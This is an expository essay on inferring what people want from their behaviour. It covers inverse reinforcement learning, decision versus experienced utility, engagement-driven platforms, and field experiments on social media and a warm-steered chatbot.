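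Economists use a similar method called *dynamic discrete choice*, and the two fields now use closely related mathematics. Economists in one study that Rawat and Rust describe inferred Danish consumers' preferences from how they owned and traded cars. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most Danes better off. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. It used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Choosing a route probably involves little craving, so the choices should be a fair guide to what travellers want.

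Even people with clear preferences don't always choose the same thing, so the program needs a rule that allows for inconsistency. The usual rule is that people choose better options exponentially more often. For two options A and B, the version in Jeon, Milli and Dragan's *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) becomes

P(A) = exp(βr_A) / [exp(βr_A) + exp(βr_B)]

where P(A) is the probability of choosing A, r_A and r_B are the rewards, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0 he chooses at random, and if it is very large he almost always takes the better one. Someone who follows this rule is *Boltzmann-rational*.

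Suppose a man likes A at 4 and B at 6, but a cue, such as the smell of A, adds 3 to how much he wants A. He then chooses as if A scored 7 and B scored 6. With β at 1, he chooses A with probability e⁷/(e⁷ + e⁶), or about 73 per cent. A program that sees enough of these choices can estimate the difference between the scores. The odds of his choosing A are about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the program infers that A is worth 1 more to him than B. That is correct as a measure of his decision utility, but he likes A 2 less than B, so anyone who took the result for enjoyment would wrongly give him A.

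More data would not correct this if the cue were always present. If it were sometimes absent, the man would choose A only about 12 per cent of the time without it, and the program could infer that the cue adds 3. His choices still wouldn't show whether the cue made A more enjoyable, as hunger does for food, or only more attractive.

The standard justifications for the rule don't cover cues, which push choices in the same direction every time. Economists assume that the chooser knows things the observer can't see, so a sensible choice looks random from outside. Jeon and colleagues instead derive the rule for someone who settles for a reward close to the best available and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible. In both accounts, departures from the better option have no consistent direction.

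Jeon and colleagues apply the rule to much more than deliberate choices. Someone who switches off a robot has chosen not to let it continue, which is evidence that the robot was about to do something bad. Even shoes lined up at the door are evidence, because someone took the trouble to arrange them. But the program has to assume what the alternatives were, and it may get them wrong. The man with the crisps chose each time between one more crisp and stopping. A program that treated the empty bowl as a choice among all possible ways to spend the evening might conclude that eating ten crisps was his favourite way to spend it.

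### When preferences and errors explain the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even a clever program can't use behaviour alone to discover the man's cue and subtract the 3 points. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into actions and contains all his biases and mistakes. His behaviour is p(R). Even a machine that could predict what he would do in any situation would still have to divide his behaviour into a planner and a reward.

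Any reward function will fit if the planner is strange enough. Three combinations fit everyone:

- The person is perfectly rational, and gets a reward of 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else.
- He is perfectly irrational and always picks the worst option, and his rewards are the reverse of those above.
- He has no preferences, and his planner would produce the same actions whatever the reward.

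The man with the crisps therefore wanted the tenth one, or hated it, or didn't care.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change which action is best, and this is harmless because the person's preferences stay in the same order. An observer can resolve other ambiguities by watching a rational person in enough different environments. That doesn't work if the person may be irrational, because different combinations of wants and irrationality could still explain the behaviour in each new environment.

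Scientists usually prefer simple explanations to rule out strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Any combination that fits a person's behaviour must contain enough information to generate it. A few more lines of code can turn that behaviour into any of the three combinations above, so these are about as short as an explanation can be. A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number influences what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine.

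Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it. They prove that reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length in any reasonable programming language. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

In practice, nobody believes that people always choose what they like least, and people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions*. A machine also needs some to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, even if its programmer doesn't notice making them.

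Words and facial expressions pose the same problem, because they are behaviour too. "I wish I hadn't eaten that" helps only if the machine assumes that people usually mean such remarks. Berridge and Robinson needed a similar assumption to connect rats' tongue movements with pleasure.

### Assumptions about people's mistakes

One fairly weak assumption is that people learn from experience, so that their average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that an observer can then infer which action someone prefers in each situation, but nothing general about how he ranks the others. The observer can infer much more if she assumes Boltzmann rationality, under which the person sometimes picks the second-best option, and does so more often than the third-best. She can then estimate the whole scale of rewards, with an accuracy that depends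 on how often the person was in each situation, but she has to assume that his mistakes are random.

Most programs make this assumption or one of two others, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). One is that people always behave optimally. The other allows them to avoid plans that are sensitive to mistakes, which can explain why a traveller takes a slightly slower train route if a missed connection on the faster one would delay him longer.

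A program that assumes random mistakes also needs an estimate of how common they are. If a person chooses A once, that choice favours A being 1 better over A being 1 worse by e^β to 1, which is less than 3 to 1 if β is 1 but nearly 150 to 1 if β is 5. A program that greatly overestimates β will therefore treat a single slip as near-proof of a preference. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) found that overestimating β does particular harm, and that estimating it from behaviour helped even when people's mistakes were systematic. But no positive value of β would correct the program's conclusion about the man and the smell of A, because β would change only how much better A seemed.

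Correcting that conclusion requires a more specific account of the mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that looks for two kinds of mistake, false belief and *hyperbolic discounting*. A person who discounts hyperbolically divides the value of something d steps away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means more impatience. Such a person may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

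In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose k is 1. A doughnut is worth 6 at once and −3 one step later, while the café is worth 1 at once and 5 one step later. The café is worth more in total, 6 compared with 3. When she sets out, the shop is five steps away and the café seven, and she values the café at 0.68 and the doughnut at 0.57. At the door of the shop, the doughnut is worth 4.5 and the café only about 1.6, so she goes in. Beth has the same tastes but can predict her own behaviour, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

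Evans and colleagues gave the program three episodes in which the same person chose doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that she preferred the café. A program that allowed only for random mistakes treated the detour as one and inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café.

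This agreement suggests that the program infers preferences somewhat as people do, but people may be wrong about each other, and both figures are close to chance. The detour also has other explanations. For example, she may have been heading to a noodle shop on the same route without knowing it was closed. The program can now allow for someone preferring what she chooses less often. It would still misjudge the man with the cue, because it models temptation as depending on how soon a reward arrives. To correct for the smell of A, a programmer would have to add the cue to the model and assume that it changes how strongly he is drawn to A but not how much he enjoys it.

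An observer might also learn more by intervening. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a person who repeatedly chooses among options that turn out well or badly, and who may misperceive the results. Suppose a café is good on 40 per cent of visits, but a man mistakes half of the bad visits for good ones, so he thinks 70 per cent of his visits were good. If he learns from his visits in the usual way, he behaves exactly like an unbiased man whose café really is good 70 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only their choices can do no better than guess which man is biased, however long she watches.

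Confirmation bias is easier to expose. In the model, people with this bias are more likely to ignore a bad result if they were confident of a good one. An observer can therefore test for it by making someone's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person will eventually give up the option, but a confident person with confirmation bias will probably keep choosing it. The test can fail if the bias doesn't depend on what the person believes. For example, someone who overlooks some good results but never mistakes a bad one for good will react to the failures as an unbiased person would.

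Even the successful test only distinguishes between two planners the researchers specified beforehand, so it doesn't overturn Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Biechy and colleagues also treat the objective outcome as what matters. But if a man enjoys bad coffee because he thinks it is good, his experienced utility is high, so by Kahneman's standard his mistake hasn't harmed him.

### A platform that wants to please its users

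Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model an online platform that uses people's behaviour to infer what they want. They compare it to a party host who sees that his guests have emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, although they were hoping he would take it away. Like the host, the platform tries to make people as happy as possible, but it can observe only their engagement, measured by the number of items they consume in a session.

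The model divides each user into an impulsive *system 1* and a forward-looking *system 2*, and treats system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. Four numbers describe a session:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
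- p, or *moreishness*, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. If it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

The session has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. After that, system 1 may keep him there for an average of p/(1 − p) more items, which have no value to system 2 and cost W each. This gives

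session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose q is 0.9, v̄ is 1.5 and W is 1. The first phase then lasts 10 items and is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5. Applying the formulas to several values of p gives these results:

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Session length if the user visits | Net utility of visiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
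| 0.83 (5/6) | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

The user never starts the session of 19 items, because System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform and it expects a loss of 4. If a platform gradually raised p, sessions would lengthen from 10 items to 15 and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net utility of zero. They suggest that this may be why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

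Moreish content can still be good for users. Suppose the items that appeal to system 1 also tend to be better, so that v̄ is 1.5 + p. As p rises from 0 to 0.68, net utility rises from 5 to about 9.7 and sessions lengthen from 10 items to about 12. If p keeps rising, sessions lengthen to about 24 items but net utility falls to zero. The platform can't tell from session lengths alone where the improvement stops.

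Engagement can mislead a platform even if its users never act on impulse. With p = 0 and W = 1, a long-winded series of instructional videos might have q = 0.9 and v̄ = 1.5, which gives 10 items and a net utility of 5. A more concise series with q = 0.8 and v̄ = 3 gives only 5 items but a net utility of 10. A platform that maximises engagement will choose the long-winded series.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways a platform could learn more. It could ask users how long they had wanted to stay, because with p at 0.8 they would have wanted 10 items but consumed 14. It could count visitors as well as time, because longer sessions with fewer visitors suggest that the content is becoming more moreish. It could also insert a break. Users who are still interested will probably continue afterwards, and those who are only hooked may leave. But to interpret their response, the platform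 has to assume how a break affects people, so it still can't rely on behaviour alone.

The model also assumes that users can accurately estimate what a visit is worth. Someone who thinks p is 0.8 when it is really 0.9 expects to gain 1 but loses 4, and may keep returning until he learns better. Returning is therefore better evidence of predicted utility than of enjoyment. The model's net utility also differs from experienced utility, because it gives no value to the last items even if the user enjoys them. System 1 behaves much like "wanting", but habit could lengthen a session in the same way.

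### What users would have to do

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead users would have to plan to correct a platform's wrong inference about what they want. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. System 2 determines whether she accepts a recommendation, and system 1 determines how long she then listens. She listens longer to the singer, so a platform that maximises listening time has reason to keep recommending those songs. To change its recommendations, she has to refuse songs she would partly enjoy.

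Refusing costs her some enjoyment now but brings better recommendations later. If other users' behaviour strongly favours the singer, refusing is worthwhile only if the number of recommendations she plans over is greater than

r(calm) / [r(calm) − r(singer)]

where r is her reward from each kind of music. If calm music is worth 5 to her and the singer 4, she must plan over more than 5 recommendations. If the singer is worth 4.5, she must plan over more than 10. If she doesn't look that far ahead, she will accept the singer every time, and the platform will never learn that she wanted something else.

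A button for showing disinterest could help, even if clicking it is slightly annoying. Suppose the annoyance of a click counts as 0.5, and she listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music. Under Shirali's formula, the necessary horizon then falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5, because she can click the button and still sometimes listen to the singer. Users who really want the singer have no reason to click, so the platform can tell her apart from them.

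Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the platform understands their strategies. The model also lets system 2 decide whether to start listening, but a cue may be strongest at that moment. The users who most need to correct a platform may therefore be the least able to do so, just as Bernheim and Rangel's addict in the hot mode couldn't refuse the drug, even to signal what he wanted.

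### Learning from faces

Some researchers have tried to learn what people like from their reactions instead of their choices. In *Learning via Social Awareness* (2018), Natasha Jaques and colleagues recorded people's facial expressions as they looked at sketches by a neural network. The researchers then adjusted the network to produce sketches that it predicted would get more positive expressions. In later tests, people rated these sketches more highly and reacted to them more positively.

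In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Yuchen Cui and colleagues used people's facial expressions to teach a program a task. People watched a program perform the task badly, and a neural network learned how their expressions related to the program's performance. The network could then rank events in the task by how good they were, using only people's faces. It also helped the program improve while people watched, and could evaluate a robot arm's movements in a different task.

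*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used brain signals instead of faces. Electrodes on the scalp detected the response that people's brains produce when they notice an error. A simulated robot arm that learned from this response became about as good at moving objects as one that learned from a detailed, hand-designed reward.

Of these signals, a smile at a sketch is the closest to "liking", since it is a reaction to the sketch itself, though people also laugh at bad drawings. A wince when a program fails at a task shows how well the person thinks the task is going, as does the brain's response to an error. These signals may be just what a robot needs to learn, but they reveal little about pleasure, because the person isn't consuming anything.

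The timing of a reaction also affects what a machine can infer from it. Suppose a phone's camera films the man with the crisps. If he looks excited when he sees the bowl, this may reflect "wanting", or the pleasure he expects. His expression as he chews is better evidence of "liking" at that moment. A program that learned from his excitement would keep offering him crisps, while one that learned from his expression as he ate would stop after about six.

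To calculate the total utility of the bowl, either program would have to track his feelings throughout and identify which expression is neutral. Neither reaction shows what he cognitively wants. A program that watched the mountaineer's face would probably infer on the first day that she wanted to go home.

A machine could infer more from reactions and choices together than from either alone. In the example with the cue, the man's choices put A 1 point ahead, while an accurate measure of his liking would put it 2 points behind, so something besides liking must add 3 points to A. That could be the cue, but it could also be habit or a good reason to choose A, such as A being healthier. The calculation also needs liking and choice to be on the same scale, which a camera can't guarantee.

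Taken with the laboratory evidence, these models suggest the following matches between signals and what they measure:

| Signal | What it best tracks | What confounds it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Decision utility | Cues, habit, false beliefs, options the person didn't notice |
| Effort | Decision utility; the extra effort a cue produces is closer to "wanting" | Expected pleasure, fatigue, ability, wanting to please an observer |
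| Attention | The pull of something at that moment, including "wanting" | Alarm, disgust, confusion, novelty, videos that start by themselves |
| Return visits | Predicted utility, if the person decided to return | Habit, reminders, faulty memory, a lack of alternatives |
| Excitement beforehand | "Wanting" | Expected pleasure, nervousness |
| Reactions during consumption | Instant "liking" | Politeness, amusement at something bad, an unexpressive face |
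| Mood afterwards | After-effects and, if the person is asked to look back, remembered utility | Other events, tiredness, relief that it is over |

### Wanting, liking and approving

Some writers were applying the neuroscience to AI before most of these models existed, many of them on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In *Are Wireheads Happy?* (2010), the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether people would enjoy direct stimulation of their brains' reward systems. He used Berridge's work to argue that a rat or a person might press a button constantly out of "wanting" rather than pleasure. A machine that inferred pleasure from the pressing would repeat the mistake neuroscientists had made about Olds's rats.

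Luke Muehlhauser, another writer on the forum, made the connection to AI explicit in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011). He was replying to people who thought a superintelligent machine would be safe if it were programmed to maximise human pleasure. He asked them to consider a version of Nozick's experience machine, then explained that the brain has separate mechanisms for desire and pleasure. This is a reasonable argument that pleasure isn't the only thing that motivates people. It is less convincing about what a machine should give them, because an addict's craving also goes beyond pleasure and few people would want a machine to satisfy it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2012 book chapter on machine ethics by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm for the view that human values are complex.

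*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Alexander, 2011) came close to part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. It imagines a robot that fires a laser at anything its camera registers as blue. The robot's program contains no goal of ridding the world of blue things, though an observer might think it does. The robot resembles the person with no preferences, whose planner would produce the same actions whatever the reward.

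In *Approving Reinforces Low-Effort Behaviors* (2011), Alexander added a third category, *approving*, to wanting and liking. It covers impulses that fit a person's idea of who he is. Any of the three can occur without the others. A man can "want" the last crisps without liking them or approving of eating them. A mountaineer can want to climb and approve of it without enjoying it. Approving is similar to cognitive wanting, but a man plotting revenge may be able to give his reasons and still be ashamed of the plan.

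None of the signals in the table measures approval well, so a machine could ask people what they approve of. But Alexander thought that approval mainly encourages behaviour that takes little effort. Someone may sincerely approve of reading philosophy but hardly ever do it, and might not be grateful to a platform that replaced all their videos with philosophy.

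## Field experiments with social media and chatbots, 2020 to 2026

People who use an app because it draws them in, and not because they enjoy it, may ask a high price to give it up and then feel better without it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) found this pattern with Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They paid a randomly chosen group of American users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median user had asked for about $100 to do so.

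People who left Facebook for four weeks spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarised. Their well-being improved slightly. Afterwards, they continued to use Facebook much less, and they wanted less money to leave it again.

An economist who relied on revealed preference would take the $100 as a measure of how much good Facebook did the user. Allcott and colleagues conclude that such valuations may be too high. The slight gain in well-being doesn't prove this, because people might value following the news or keeping in touch with relatives even if it doesn't make them happier. The fall in the price is stronger evidence, because four weeks away had changed the users much more than it had changed Facebook. They may have found life without it better than they had predicted,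 lost the habit of checking it, or stopped meeting the cues that made them "want" to check it. Any of these would lower the price, but only the last involves "wanting" in Berridge's sense.

### Limits that people set for themselves

In a second experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021) tried to measure habit and self-control separately. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones to record their screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting.

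Randomly chosen participants could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. This lasting reduction is what one would expect if using the apps today makes people want to use them more tomorrow.

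Participants predicted these after-effects quite accurately but hardly acted on their predictions. They learned about the payments three weeks in advance, and cutting back early would have weakened the habit and made the paid weeks easier. Yet they cut back only 12 per cent as much in those three weeks as the researchers' model predicted for people who paid full attention to the habit.

Allcott and colleagues also gave some participants, again chosen at random, a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. In most cases people couldn't override a limit at once, and could change it only from the next day. Although nobody paid them to use the tool, 78 per cent set limits strict enough to restrict their use and kept those limits into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks.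 Bad forecasting can't explain much of this, since the control group underestimated its future use by only about six minutes a day.

The best-known estimate is that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of the use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. *Digital addiction evidence and policy implications* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) puts it at about a third. The 48 minutes come from a model, whereas the 22 minutes come directly from the experiment. The model gives a larger number because using an app less today also weakens the habit, which reduces use later. It assumes, among other things, that demand for screen time follows a straight line. The participants had volunteered through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram early in the coronavirus pandemic, so they may not be typical.

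A "self-control problem" here means using an app more than one would have chosen to in advance. That is a conflict between two choices, like the man's decision at noon to eat no crisps and his decision at eight to eat them. It doesn't show that he fails to enjoy the crisps, or that people fail to enjoy the extra 22 minutes. People paid to cut their use did score higher on an index of well-being, but mainly because they could concentrate better and were less distracted. Changes in their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were small enough to be due to chance.

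Allcott and colleagues want policymakers to help users follow their own long-run preferences, which favours the earlier choice over the later one. The experiment gives some support for this, because people kept renewing the limits after living with them for weeks, and would have stopped if they had regretted them.

### Staying because everyone else does

People could also use an app they wish didn't exist without any failure of self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on three changes, each lasting four weeks:

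1. The student deactivates his account while everyone else carries on as usual.
2. He deactivates it when the other participating students at his university have been asked to do the same.
3. All the participating students deactivate their accounts, including him.

For the third change, students could ask to be paid or offer to pay. The researchers told them, truthfully, that they would carry out a mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the university's students.

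Some of the dollar amounts changed between the 2023 draft and the version published in 2025, but the conclusion didn't. The Hamilton Project, a policy programme at the Brookings Institution, reports that TikTok users valued their own access at $55 on average, and at $39 if fewer people on campus were using it. But they would have paid $24 to switch TikTok off for everyone, themselves included. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, these averages imply the following values:

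| Situation | Average value to a TikTok user |
|---|---|
| No participating student uses TikTok | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including him | −$24 |
| Everyone uses it except him | −$79 |

A student in this position is right to use TikTok, because quitting by himself would leave him another $55 worse off. He is also right to wish it would disappear. He doesn't crave it, misremember it or misjudge how much he will enjoy it. He resembles a drug user who takes a dose to avoid withdrawal, except that other people's behaviour causes the discomfort. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*. In their 2023 draft, 64 per cent of TikTok's active users and 48 per cent of Instagram's put a negative value on the platform's existence. The most common reason they gave for still using it was fear of missing out, which Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2026) also describe as a key reason for using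 social media.

To check whether the students disliked technology companies in general or liked the idea of a mass switch-off, the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, which people have little reason to use just because others do. Students put a large positive value on the existence of map apps. On average, they put the chance that the Instagram switch-off would go ahead at about 45 per cent, and those who thought it more likely put an even lower value on Instagram's existence. The students therefore seem to have meant their answers, although a student could still want TikTok gone because he disapproves of its effect on other people.

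The Facebook experiment doesn't fit this explanation well. Its participants left while their friends stayed, which should have been the worst of the three situations, yet they felt slightly better. Perhaps Facebook in 2018 was easier to leave than TikTok in 2023, especially for people older than college students. Or people may overestimate how much they will mind missing out, just as they overestimate how long they will be upset by losing an election. In that case the trap would depend partly on a mistaken prediction. The student experiment can't settle this because it measured what students would pay, not how they felt after leaving.

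Either way, the trap shows the risk of inferring people's wants from their behaviour. The student's visits to TikTok show that he prefers using it to being left out. A program that compared using TikTok only with not using it himself would rate TikTok as good for him, because he never gets to choose a campus without it.

### What Twitter's ranking showed people

A platform that ranks posts by engagement treats each click as a sign that the user wants similar posts. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether someone would repost a tweet, reply to it or stay on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether users valued what such an algorithm chose for them.

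In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The researchers needed the second set because an angry feed might only mean that a user follows angry people, whereas any difference between the two sets comes from the ranking.

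The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), sadness (0.22) and anxiety (0.23). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (both by 0.24). After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own. People did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked.

This is good evidence that engagement is a poor guide to which political tweets people want, but weaker evidence that people engage with things they don't enjoy. Readers said the algorithm's tweets made them feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to reduce the unpleasant feelings, reasoning that people return to a platform that makes them feel good. Instead it seems to have favoured tweets that provoked strong feelings of any kind.

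The researchers then simulated a timeline that ranked tweets by how much each person wanted to see more like them. It had less anger, partisanship and hostility. But it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with, and the drop in hostility may have come partly from showing them fewer tweets from their opponents. The researchers asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter, which is closer to measuring cognitive wanting than enjoyment. And since nobody used the simulated timeline, the audit can't show whether people would have been happier with it or would soon have stopped using it.

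### News feeds that young adults would build

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave young Americans one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts, half from high-quality sources and half from low-quality ones such as conspiracy sites. They then asked participants to divide ten coins among eight new posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content belonged in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality posts, but while scrolling they had not engaged more with high-quality posts than with low-quality ones.

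The researchers interviewed only people who showed a gap, so their final sample of 20, aged 19 to 24, can't be used to estimate how common the gap is. Their test for it was easy to meet. People counted as having a gap if they engaged with a kind of low-quality post after giving it one coin or none. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so a person could qualify by clicking on something they wanted only a little less than average. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 qualified.

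In the interviews, each participant built a feed from 15 posts for an imaginary person, such as a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. Most put trustworthy sources at the top and included both political sides. Their feeds were less similar to a ranking by total engagement than random selections from the same posts were. Participants mostly found their own feeds more satisfying than the engagement ranking, which one called a "war zone". One also complained of getting a flood of conspiracy posts after liking a single one.

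Kim and colleagues found that the hand-built feeds contained about as much political variety as the engagement ranking, and suggest that ranking by stated preferences needn't create an echo chamber. This seems to conflict with the Twitter audit, but the Twitter users said what they wanted to see themselves, whereas the young adults decided what somebody else ought to see. People may sincerely approve of balance and still want less of it in their own feeds than in other people's. Four of the 20 young adults built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately, thinking like a company that wants to keep its users, and the other two did so because they didn't know which news sources were reliable.

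### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

A chatbot's developer can change how the chatbot talks, whereas a social media feed only selects from posts that people have already written. If users prefer a warm and chatty version, the developer can train it to be warmer. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people talk to such a chatbot for a month, explicitly to see whether "liking" and "wanting" would diverge.

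The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model much smaller than the leading chatbots. Such a model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained an additional list, a *steering vector*. Adding it partway through the model's calculations makes the replies friendlier, and subtracting it makes them colder. A multiplier, λ, sets the strength. At λ = 1 the chatbot jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have lived experiences and shows an interest in the user. At λ = −1 it is formal and distant. Written instructions could produce similar styles, but a user can persuade a chatbot to ignore them. When the researchers simulated such attempts, the steered model barely changed.

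Of 2,028 British adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 completed the month. Each talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to either emotional topics or debates about British policy, and to a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

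After each conversation, people rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. The warm versions (λ above 0) began 11 points ahead of the cold ones (λ below 0) on engagement, but their lead had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Their helpfulness ratings were never clearly higher. People preferred a moderately warm chatbot to a very warm one, and most measures of attachment peaked near λ = 0.5. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models for warmth and found that it had increased from 2023 to 2025. The typical 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.3.

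Meanwhile, people became more attached. Every Friday they rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which the researchers call *separation distress*. Ratings averaged 6 points higher for the warm versions. Average ratings rose by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with warmer versions. People who had talked to a warm version also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. But people's sense that the chatbot understood them declined over the month, and did so faster with warmer versions.

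The warm versions left people in a slightly better mood than the cold ones, by 2.5 points, but this advantage shrank too. After a month, their estimated effect on emotional health, a combined score for well-being, depression and anxiety, was zero (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). The effect on loneliness and social connection was 0.04, which could be due to chance. The confidence intervals are narrow, so a month of using a warm version almost certainly has no large effect on the average person, good or bad.

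In the abstract, Kirk and colleagues go further and say that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit, which doesn't quite fit the results. People who debated policy for a month ended with better emotional health than people who had only one conversation, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. People who discussed their feelings for a month did no better than the one-conversation group. The researchers did randomise the topic among those who talked to the chatbot all month, and discussing feelings led to slightly worse emotional health than discussing policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). They suggest that the conversations about feelings took the place of something better and did no direct harm.

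### Did wanting and liking separate?

Kirk and colleagues conclude that "wanting" and "liking" moved in opposite directions. People liked the warm chatbot less over time, but became sadder to leave it and keener on AI companions. If they are right, the experiment is an example of this happening in humans outside drug use and illness. But the evidence has several weaknesses.

Liking for the warm versions fell only slightly. Their engagement ratings dropped by 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3 points on a 100-point scale over the month. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per conversation, or between 3 and 4 points, so more than half of the narrowing from 11 points to 4 came from people liking the cold versions more. The warm versions were still rated higher at the end. People were most attached to the kind of chatbot they also liked most, as we would expect if wanting follows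 liking.

Distress rose mainly in the fourth and last week. In the first three weeks, "finished this week" meant a break until Monday, but in the fourth it meant losing the chatbot for good. Participants might well have reported more distress that week even if their attachment had not changed. This doesn't explain why distress rose faster with the warmer versions, but the evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.045).

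Sadness at an ending also differs from the "wanting" that makes a rat press a lever harder when a light comes on. People can report this sadness, and they may have good reasons for it. Someone can be sad to finish a novel without feeling any pull to start it again. The question about future companionship measures a stated intention, which is cognitive wanting or predicted utility. People's attendance reveals little about how much they wanted to talk, because the researchers paid them to come.

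The study's only behavioural measure of attachment was whether participants said goodbye to the chatbot. At the end, they learned that the servers would shut down, and could either have a last conversation or leave at once. They were paid a fixed wage, so staying took extra time for no extra money. Forty-four per cent stayed, and these people had reported much more distress than those who left (65.6 against 35.9). People who had talked to the chatbot for a month were about twice as likely to stay as people who had talked to it once. But on average, people who used the warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people who used the cold ones (p = 0.39), because a surprising number of those with the coldest version also stayed. Some people may have stayed out of politeness, curiosity or hope for a friendlier ending. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version,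 16 per cent felt worse about it afterwards.

Kirk and colleagues also classified each person by whether his liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month. They used the ratings of likeability and engagement for liking, and separation distress for wanting:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

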